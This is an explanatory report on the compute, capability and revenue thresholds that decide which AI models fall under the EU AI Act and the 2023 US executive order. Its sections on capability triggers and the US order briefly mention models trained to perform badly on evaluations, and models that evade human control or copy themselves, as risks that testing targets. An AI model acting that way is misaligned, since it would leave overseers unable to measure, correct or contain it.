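# Compute, capability and revenue thresholds that decide which AI models must be tested before release

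## What decides whether an AI model must be tested

Several governments require developers to test their most advanced AI models before release, or to report the tests they have run, and leading AI companies have made similar promises. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Thorough testing takes a lot of work, and most models are too weak to justify it. Every such law or promise therefore needs a coverage trigger, which is the condition that determines which models or developers it applies to. Those models or developers are its covered population.

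Rules that require similar tests can cover very different sets of models. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations in training. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on taking office, set one of 10^26, ten times as many. Other rules depend on the developer's revenue or spending, on what a model can do, or on how many people use it.

Most triggers are thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule in which a regulator or company compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives closer scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. Older fields of law also use thresholds. US labour law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from record-keeping duties, and the Federal Reserve supervises banks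 more strictly once their assets reach $250 billion. Both thresholds are meant to match the burden to the risk, but they impose a sharp cutoff on something that varies by degrees.

### Picking models and deciding what follows

A threshold in a testing rule can determine either which models someone should examine or what the developer must do once the results are in, such as adding security measures or holding back the release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) draws this distinction with two examples. The AI Act uses a compute threshold to identify models whose developers face stricter requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ties particular model abilities to particular safety measures.

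Environmental regulators have long separated deciding what to investigate from deciding what to do about it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose ecological risk assessments begin by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a given concentration. A fuller assessment follows only if it does. The first measurement can be cheap and rough because it only triggers a closer look, but a measurement that decided the remedy would have to be much better.

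### Four kinds of trigger

The quantities that rules use fall into four groups, which differ in when a developer can know the answer.

| Trigger | What it measures | When a developer can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The number of operations that go into training the model | As an estimate before training, and more exactly once training ends |
| Capability | What the model can do, for example its score on a test of finding software flaws | During or after training, once somebody has run the tests |
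| Developer size | The company's revenue, spending or headcount | Before training, from the company's own accounts |
| Public reach | How many people or businesses use the model | After release |

The last column matters for a rule about testing before release. As *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out, a developer can hardly follow rules on how to handle training data if it learns only after deployment that they applied. A count of users is even less suitable, since a new model has no users until it is released. A capability trigger is partly circular, because somebody has to test the model to find out whether the rule requires a test. It can still work, but only if a quick check of many models comes before the thorough examination of a few.

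Developer size is easy to establish in advance, but it describes the company, not the model. The California working group cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small organisation with a hugely influential model, and added that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might look small by conventional measures such as headcount. A size test could also cover an enormous firm in another industry that was only trying out AI. The group therefore advised against ordinary company-size measures that ignore how the AI industry works. In general, it recommended choosing the quantity that fits the rule's purpose, and by that standard a revenue test makes sense where legislators mainly want to protect start-ups.

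### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as a multiplication. The total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so a week at that rate comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

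For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing in AI, the 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. About two are needed to make a prediction (the forward pass), and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards (the backward pass).

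N should include only the parameters that are active for a given token. In a dense model, that means all of them. Many newer models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active per token, and 17 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the active parameters, which is far below the European threshold. Using all 400 billion would wrongly put the model well above the threshold, at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

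Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published the figures. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, it is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is also 3.8 × 10^25, which is nearly four times the European threshold but only 38 per cent of the American one.

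A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the AI Act, accepts either method, or any other, as long as the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. An error of that size would not matter for Llama 3.1 405B, because the resulting range, about 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, lies between the two thresholds. It matters only for models close to a threshold, and many are far from one. *Thomson* (2026), the developer's own paper on the Thomson models, puts the larger model at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Even if every chip had run at full speed throughout, the total would have been 7.1 × 10^23, about a fourteenth of the European threshold.

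It is harder to decide which operations to count. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pre-training) and then refine it with further training, such as fine-tuning on selected examples. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argued in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added only around 1 per cent to the total, and that outside companies fine-tune the same model so often that recounting each time would be impractical. The AI Act instead counts computation from all activities that improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. The same model could therefore have different totals under the two rules.

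### What the two lines cost in money

*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, written by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in March 2024, converts the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations into dollars. Clark assumed Nvidia H100 chips rented at $2 an hour and running at 40 per cent of a peak speed of about 2,000 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost about $69 million. He multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which gave about $104 million for 10^26 operations and $10.4 million for 10^25.

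These estimates use early 2024 prices and depend heavily on their assumptions. Clark uses the chip's speed for low-precision, 8-bit arithmetic. In one of its worked examples, the Commission uses 989 trillion operations a second for the same chip, which would roughly double his cost estimate. Heim and Koessler reached $7 million and $70 million, close to Clark's figures before his allowance for failures, but they left out salaries and all computing beyond the final large training run. They also cited research in which the computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubled about every two years, so a fixed compute threshold becomes cheaper to reach over time.

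The dollar figures show which companies each threshold was likely to affect. Clark thought very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many companies, including some European ones, had spent more than $10 million. He predicted the EU would have to regulate more companies than it expected.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's paper is still the fullest argument for starting with compute. It rests mainly on the claim that compute correlates with what a model can do. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the computation used in training and the model's error in predicting text. Lower error tends to come with greater ability, and greater ability with greater potential for harm, though all of these links are loose. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how early versions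 of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped with little warning from the prediction error.

The second consideration is that compute can be estimated before training begins. A large training run occupies tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars, so companies already estimate its size for their budgets. If a regulator asks for that estimate in advance, the developer has time to secure its systems and arrange the tests. Heim and Koessler considered capability tests and user numbers as alternatives but rejected both for this first step because the results arrive too late. They also doubted capability tests because it is difficult to prove that a model lacks an ability, and a company could choose easy tests or train a model to do badly on them. By contrast, a company that cuts compute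 to escape a rule generally ends up with a weaker model.

They also argued that outsiders can check compute, because companies that rent out computing capacity can see how much a customer uses without seeing the model or its training data. This is possible in principle, but it is currently the weakest part of their case because regulators would still have to build the means to do it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of confirming them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that capability may be easier for outsiders to check than compute, since they may be able to repeat a capability test, while checking compute may require the power to monitor a developer's computing resources.

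Finally, using more compute costs more money. A compute threshold that costs millions of dollars to reach excludes most start-ups and university laboratories without a separate exemption, although falling prices gradually weaken this protection.

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and argue that it should not determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs. They would use it to trigger notification, model evaluations and risk assessments, then choose safeguards based on the results. A few precautions, such as protecting the model against theft, could apply from the start, provided the developer may drop them if the tests show they are unnecessary.

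Other writers mostly take the same position. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, treats compute in its *Issue Brief* as a stand-in until capability thresholds mature. The California working group said that rules should not use compute alone. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service with Heim among its authors, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) still rate compute the best measure available before deployment, though they concede that its link with capability has weakened. They would use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. As recently as September 2026, *Beyond Training* called compute thresholds "a useful pre-screen". This agreement covers only the first of the two jobs.

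### False positives and false negatives

Any trigger produces false positives, which are models that meet it but lack the dangerous abilities the rule is meant to find, and false negatives, which are models that have those abilities but do not meet it. Under a headcount test, a harmless experiment at a large bank would be a false positive, and a powerful model from a very small company would be a false negative.

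Lowering a compute threshold means that fewer dangerous models escape testing, but more harmless ones have to be tested. Heim and Koessler compared three thresholds against the models of 2024. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover only models beyond the most advanced of the time, and might miss dangerous ones that already existed. A threshold of 10^25 would cover the leading models, and 10^24 would add a wide safety margin but require many evaluations that found nothing. They suggested that regulators might also leave a roughly tenfold margin, because later refinements can make an existing model considerably more capable.

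How serious each mistake is depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. If the model is only selected for examination, a false positive means the developer and the regulator have to carry out an unneeded evaluation, which then corrects the mistake. Nothing similar corrects a false negative, because nobody is required to examine the model, and that is a reason to set a first filter fairly low. If crossing the threshold directly triggers a requirement for expensive safeguards, false positives are much more serious, so Heim and Koessler argue that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold.

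Combining thresholds also changes the balance between false positives and false negatives. If a law covers a model only when the model exceeds a compute threshold and its developer exceeds a revenue threshold, the revenue condition can only remove models from coverage. The law will therefore have no more false positives than the compute threshold alone, and no fewer false negatives. If exceeding either threshold is enough, the revenue condition can only add models, so the effect is reversed.

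## The EU AI Act: a presumption at 10^25 FLOP and designation by the Commission

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Its duties fall on a model's "provider", meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, must also test them for dangerous abilities.

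The rules also apply to American and Chinese companies that supply a model in the EU. Releasing a model for free under an open-source licence removes some of the paperwork, unless the model is classed as a systemic-risk model.

### The legal test and the presumption

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model is classed as a systemic-risk model if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. The Commission confirms in its July 2025 guidelines that it does not read "high impact capabilities" as a fixed level of ability.

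The Act treats training compute as evidence of a model's capabilities. If a developer trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. The presumption is rebuttable, so the model counts as a systemic-risk model unless its provider persuades the Commission that it is not. A model trained with less compute, such as 9 × 10^24 FLOP, still meets the legal test if it is as capable as the best models available.

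Recital 111 of the Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, describes compute as one of several approximations for capability and 10^25 FLOP as an "initial threshold". It calls for the Commission to adjust the figure over time and add benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models.

Until the Commission adds those benchmarks, the law has a gap below the threshold. According to the guidelines, a provider currently has to notify the Commission only if its model crosses 10^25 FLOP or if the provider makes a large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. If a company found a very efficient training method and matched the best models with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, its model would meet the definition in Article 51. But the company would not have to notify the Commission, which would have to discover the model for itself.

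### Notifying the Commission

*Article 52* of the AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition, or after it learns that the model will meet it. Providers often know before training, because the guidelines expect them to estimate total training compute before pre-training starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has to notify the Commission then. It reports the estimate to two significant figures and explains its method.

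A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting the compute it uses. Suppose a company plans to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, then decides to add 3 × 10^24 FLOP of further training before release. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the two-week notification period begins when the company learns that the extra training will put it over the threshold. Renaming the refined version would not restart the count, because the guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model's life.

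### Rebutting the presumption

With its notification, the provider can argue that the model should not count as a systemic-risk model. It has to show that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. The obvious way is to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished, and strongly advises the provider to describe the model's size, design, training data and training methods.

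The European Commission places the burden of proof on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It also considers how far the model is above 10^25 FLOP, so the provider of a model at 1.2 × 10^25 should have an easier case than the provider of one at 10^26. A company cannot rebut the presumption by arguing that its filters prevent misuse, because the law already requires such safeguards for systemic-risk models.

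A provider that sends arguments to the European Commission must still carry out its duties while it waits for a decision. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, if the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it notifies the provider. If it rejects them, the duties have applied since the model crossed the threshold. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so even a provider with a good case could have to carry out all of the duties for a while.

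After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, for example because further training has made the model much more capable. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model separately.

### Designation and Annex XIII

The Commission can designate a particular model as a systemic-risk model in two situations. The first is when a model is above the threshold and its provider failed to notify the Commission. The duties then apply from the date when the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine. The second is when the Commission finds a model equivalent to the most advanced ones, whatever its training compute. The duties then begin when the provider learns of the decision.

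The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts. The panel may send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51, according to *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of that article.

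Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires a simple majority of members to support an alert, which means at least 31 of the 60. The alert then goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025) gives the office two weeks to process a complete alert and allows it to close the matter without acting.

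The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act when it decides whether a model is equivalent to the most advanced ones. *Annex XIII*, a copy of the list by the compliance firm Prighter, begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. The Commission may use the cost, duration or energy consumption of training in place of the compute figure. The list also includes the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images. Recital 111 adds the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, and its numbers of business and end users. A model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU, the figure usually cited, is presumed to have a high impact because of its reach.

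The annex has no formula for combining these criteria, so although a provider can check its training compute against the threshold, it cannot calculate whether the Commission will designate its model. The criterion on users could bring a very popular model trained with little compute under the testing rules, but only after its release. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an outside study published by the Commission's research service, examines this criterion.

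From six months after designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reassess the model if it has new and detailed reasons. This could help a company whose model has been overtaken by newer ones. Article 52 does not offer this procedure to a provider whose model is covered by the compute presumption, since that provider presents its arguments with its notification.

### What counts as a general-purpose model, and which compute counts

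These rules apply only to general-purpose models. The Act's definition depends on whether a model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. This is hard to check, so the 2025 guidelines add a rough numerical test. A model is probably general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold.

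The European Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because that is typically the compute used to train a model with about a billion parameters. Eight such models it examined ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The figure is only an indication, and the guidelines give examples of models that exceed it and still fall outside the rules. A model that only transcribes speech is too narrow, even at 10^24 FLOP, and so is one that only plays chess or predicts the weather. An unusually versatile model below 10^23 FLOP can still be covered.

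The Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to the total computing that improves a model before deployment, and the guidelines cover many of the difficult cases in detail.

| Use of computing | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic (machine-made) training data, including any that the developer discards | Yes |
| Training an earlier model whose weights (its learned parameters) the developer builds into the new one | Yes |
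| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing the model | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
| Training a stronger model from which the new one learns by distillation | No |
| Training a separate model to score the new one's answers | No |

If a developer has a model write 100 practice problems and trains on the best 10, it must count the computing for all 100, because it needed them all to find those 10. Using less precise arithmetic does not reduce the total either, since an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. However, a developer that distills a stronger model into a new one does not have to count the computing used to train the stronger model. This gives developers one way to stay below the threshold, even though the new model inherits some of the stronger model's ability.

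Leaving tests out of the compute count is sensible, because a developer should not move closer to the threshold by testing more thoroughly. Other exclusions will be harder to apply. An experiment may teach researchers something and produce data they later use for training, and the provider makes the first judgement about how to count the experiment's compute.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. However, the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

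### Companies that modify another company's model

Many businesses train an existing model further for their own purposes. If each of them became the provider of a new model, thousands of small projects could come under the rules. Under the guidelines, therefore, a company that modifies a model counts as the provider of the result only if the change is significant. The indicative threshold is more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

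Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, shows how this works. One third of that is:

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a company trains the model further with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 32 per cent of the original amount. It does not become a provider and has no duty under these rules to test the result. If a second company uses 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 34 per cent, it becomes the provider of the modified model. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the law presumes that the modified version is one too, and the second company must notify the Commission and carry out its own evaluations. At the prices Clark assumed in 2024, the second company would spend about $1 million more on computing than the first.

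The first company used more than 10^25 FLOP on its modification alone. If it had used that much to train a new model, it would have had to notify the Commission. The outcomes differ because the one-third rule is relative to the computation used to train the original model. The Commission reasons that the same change takes more computation on a larger model, so a fixed figure would treat companies that modify small models differently from those that modify large ones.

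Meta published its training figures, but many developers do not. If the company modifying a model cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines instead set the cutoff at a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. The original developer's secrecy can therefore bring another company under the testing rules. If Meta had kept its figures secret and nobody could estimate them, both companies would have been far above the cutoff.

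For now the rule affects few companies. Heim and Koessler put typical fine-tuning at 1 per cent of the original model's training compute, about a thirtieth of what the rule requires. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach a third and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The rule also leaves a gap just below the 10^25 threshold. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total exceeds 10^25, but neither has to notify the Commission because the second company added less than a third of the original compute.

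### What testing follows, and whether it must come before release

Article 55, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods. This must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously. Providers must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks the Commission has in mind, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over the model.

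The Act requires the provider to assess risks continuously, starting during development, but it does not require the European Commission to approve each model before release. The Commission expects more thorough assessments at regular intervals and "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model", which plainly include the decision to put it on the market.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote in 2025 to set out ways of complying with the Act, is more explicit about timing. Companies that sign it commit to completing a full risk assessment and sending the AI Office a report before they put a systemic-risk model on the market. This commitment is in the chapter on safety and security, which applies only to systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's overview for providers. The chapters on transparency and copyright are relevant to all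 general-purpose models. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 and explain to the AI Office how it does so. The guidelines state that such a company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. For most leading developers, coverage under the AI Act therefore means testing before release, but the Code contains the clearest commitment to that timing.

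The Act treats a model as released, or put on the market, when a company offers it for download or through an online service, or uses it internally for work that is essential to a service the company sells. The definition excludes models that stay in the laboratory for research. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, so Meta still has time to meet the duties for Llama 3.1 405B, even if the model is above the threshold.

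### The dispute over the level

Critics who think 10^25 FLOP is too low can cite the threshold's stated purpose. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which at the time came from "a handful of companies". Llama 3.1 405B was already far above that level, and Clark's cost estimate suggested that many firms could afford to reach it. As more models cross the threshold, it becomes less useful for identifying the most advanced ones. Erben and colleagues wanted compute to pick out only 10 to 20 models.

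The argument for a low threshold is that a provider whose model is wrongly included can show that it is less capable than the leading models, while nobody has to report a dangerous model below the threshold. Raising the threshold would increase the number of such models. The German trade publication Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* points out that an efficient model can develop more dangerous abilities than a wasteful one just above 10^25. This is an argument against relying on compute at all, but also against raising the threshold.

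This defence depends on how well the exit works. Heim and Koessler wanted compute to select models for a closer look, not to decide the safeguards. But in the EU, crossing the threshold triggers all the duties at once, and they continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. The word "exceptionally" is also a problem, because it suits a threshold that mostly catches leading models and occasionally catches a weak one. If most models above 10^25 FLOP are well behind the leaders, the exit would have to become routine.

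However, a provider in that position should have an easy case to make. The legal test compares its model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and benchmark results can quickly show a large gap. If the Commission accepted such cases within weeks, a low threshold would be only a small burden. If it took many months or required much more evidence, the critics would be right that the threshold imposes serious duties on the wrong companies.

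The Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to adopt delegated acts updating the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission adopts these acts itself, and they take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold, but the Act does not specify whether it should rise or fall. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, which would support a lower threshold if the aim were to catch every model above a certain level of danger. Cheaper computing lets the leading companies train much larger models, which would support a higher threshold if the aim were to catch only the most advanced. The definition of high-impact capabilities fits the second aim better.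 The Commission could also keep 10^25 FLOP and add benchmarks, as Recital 111 suggests, which would address efficient models more directly than changing the threshold.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, came into force in July 2026 and did not change Article 51. The official text consolidated to 27 July 2026 still has the original threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### Enforcement since August 2026

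Since 2 August 2025, the duties for general-purpose models have applied and the Commission has been able to designate models and rule on rebuttals. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so it can now demand information, conduct its own evaluations of a model, require changes, have a model recalled from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

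The AI Office used the first of these powers within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One set, on safety, security and independent outside evaluations, went to developers that included some of the most advanced, according to remarks attributed to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

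Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab 48 describes the replies as being about safety measures, but Mondaq connects that number with copyright and training data, so it is not a reliable count of companies with systemic-risk models. A company that receives a request has not necessarily broken the law.

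Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The AI Office must therefore have provisionally judged which providers had such models, but the Commission did not name the companies that received the questions.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission's web page for the article links to the 2025 guidelines but not to a list. Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish providers' arguments or its decisions on them. Even with a complete list, outsiders might not be able to tell whether a model was missing because the Commission had accepted a rebuttal, because its training compute was below 10^25 FLOP, or because its provider had never notified the Commission.

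## The 2023 US executive order: reporting above 10^26 FLOP

The United States set a compute threshold before the European Union did, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls this threshold the first working example of one. The order required companies to report to the federal government on their largest models, including the results of any safety tests. It did not forbid companies to release a model or impose a general duty to test one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York, Illinois and South Korea have since used its figure of 10^26 operations in their own rules.

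### The three thresholds

Section 4.2 of the order set two thresholds for models and one for computing clusters, the groups of linked machines on which companies train models (Federal Register, 2023).

| What the threshold applied to | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
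| A cluster in a single data centre, with network connections above 100 gigabits a second | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second |

The two model thresholds are totals, like the EU's 10^25, while the cluster threshold is a speed. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press story from 2024, mistakenly gives the general threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which is a million times the speed in the order. A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations per second would reach the general threshold in under two weeks:

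10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

At 40 per cent of peak speed, the share Clark assumed in his cost estimates, a cluster at the order's reporting threshold would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. The order therefore required reports on any cluster that could train a reportable model in about a month, whether or not its owner planned to train one.

All three figures applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting. The order told the secretary to do this after consulting the secretaries of state, defence and energy and the director of national intelligence, and to update the conditions regularly.

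The order's stated target was the "dual-use foundation model", a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or could easily be made so. The Commerce Department repeated this definition in the Federal Register (2024). Examples of such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control. Because a developer could not know before training whether a model would fit this description, the interim thresholds covered "any model" above the compute figures. Section 4.2 had no equivalent of the European rebuttal, so a company with a weak model above 10^26 FLOP would still have had to report, though reporting is far less burdensome than a full set of safeguards.

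Section 4.2 also used 10^26 for foreign customers of American cloud companies. It told Commerce to propose rules requiring the cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. A model met the interim test if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the 10^20 threshold. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations on a slower cluster, over a longer period, would not have met the test.

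### What companies had to report

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether industry can support national defence. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, who held their models' weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from attack. They also had to report the results of adversarial tests, known as red-team tests.

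The order asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance for these tests. Until the institute did so, companies had to hand over the results of any red-team testing they had done of a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software to influence events, or copy or spread itself. A company that had not tested its model for help with biological weapons had no results on that risk to report.

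Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the order did not require red-teaming, but they expected the reporting duty to push companies into it, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible. That is plausible for a few well-known companies that deal with the government regularly. But such pressure is weaker than a legal duty, and section 4.2 did not require companies to send the government their results before release.

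Commerce began collecting information without waiting for a regulation. On 26 January 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. BIS treats survey answers as confidential, so outsiders could not see which models the companies reported.

### The September 2024 proposal

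In September 2024 BIS proposed permanent quarterly reporting. A company would have to notify the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would list the runs planned until 15 October. BIS would then send questions about training, security and red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

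This trigger depends on a plan, so it applies before the model exists. Suppose a company decides in March to start a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations in August. It would have to notify BIS by 15 April, about four months before training began. It would have no test results yet, so BIS would have to ask for them in a later quarter. The proposal set no deadline linked to release, so a company might have released the model before reporting the tests.

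The proposal counted a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training, as two operations, so a developer could not halve its total by treating the pair as one. It also counted fine-tuning as training. However, the trigger referred to a single training run, and BIS did not explain whether a company should add up separate runs on the same model. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for later refinement would exceed 10^26 only if the two were added together, as they clearly would be under the EU's guidelines.

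For clusters, BIS raised the network speed to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. It also specified that the 10^20 figure excludes "sparsity", a chip feature that doubles the advertised speed by skipping zeros. Clark had pointed out that the speeds on the data sheet for Nvidia's H100 include sparsity, which generally does not help in training. About 25,000 H100s would reach the threshold if sparsity counted, compared with about 50,000 without it at Clark's 8-bit speed, or about 100,000 at the lower speed the European Commission uses in its example.

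The reporting duty would have applied to organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. A Chinese company that trained a model in China and offered it to American users would therefore not have had to report it, whereas the EU's rules depend on where a company supplies the model.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all well-resourced technology companies. It estimated that the reports would take about 5,000 hours a year in total. The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), a response from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, objected to using compute thresholds.

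### After the revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148. Executive Order 14179 then required a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told them to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the fate of the Commerce proposal as uncertain after these orders. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the proposal as not finalised in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), although that summary uses a copy from November 2024. Because a proposed rule is not binding, companies never had a duty to file the quarterly reports.

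The legal authority behind the proposal probably still exists. BIS relied on Defense Production Act powers that an older order, 13603, had delegated to Commerce. Trump's revocation of the 2023 order removed the instruction to collect these reports, but a later administration could use the same authority to ask for them again. In 2026 the federal government turned to a classified capability test instead.

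### Where the figure of 10^26 came from

Section 4.2 of the order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. The best public explanation is in a TIME article, *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023). A Biden administration official told the magazine that the government set the threshold so that existing models would fall below it but the next generation probably would not.

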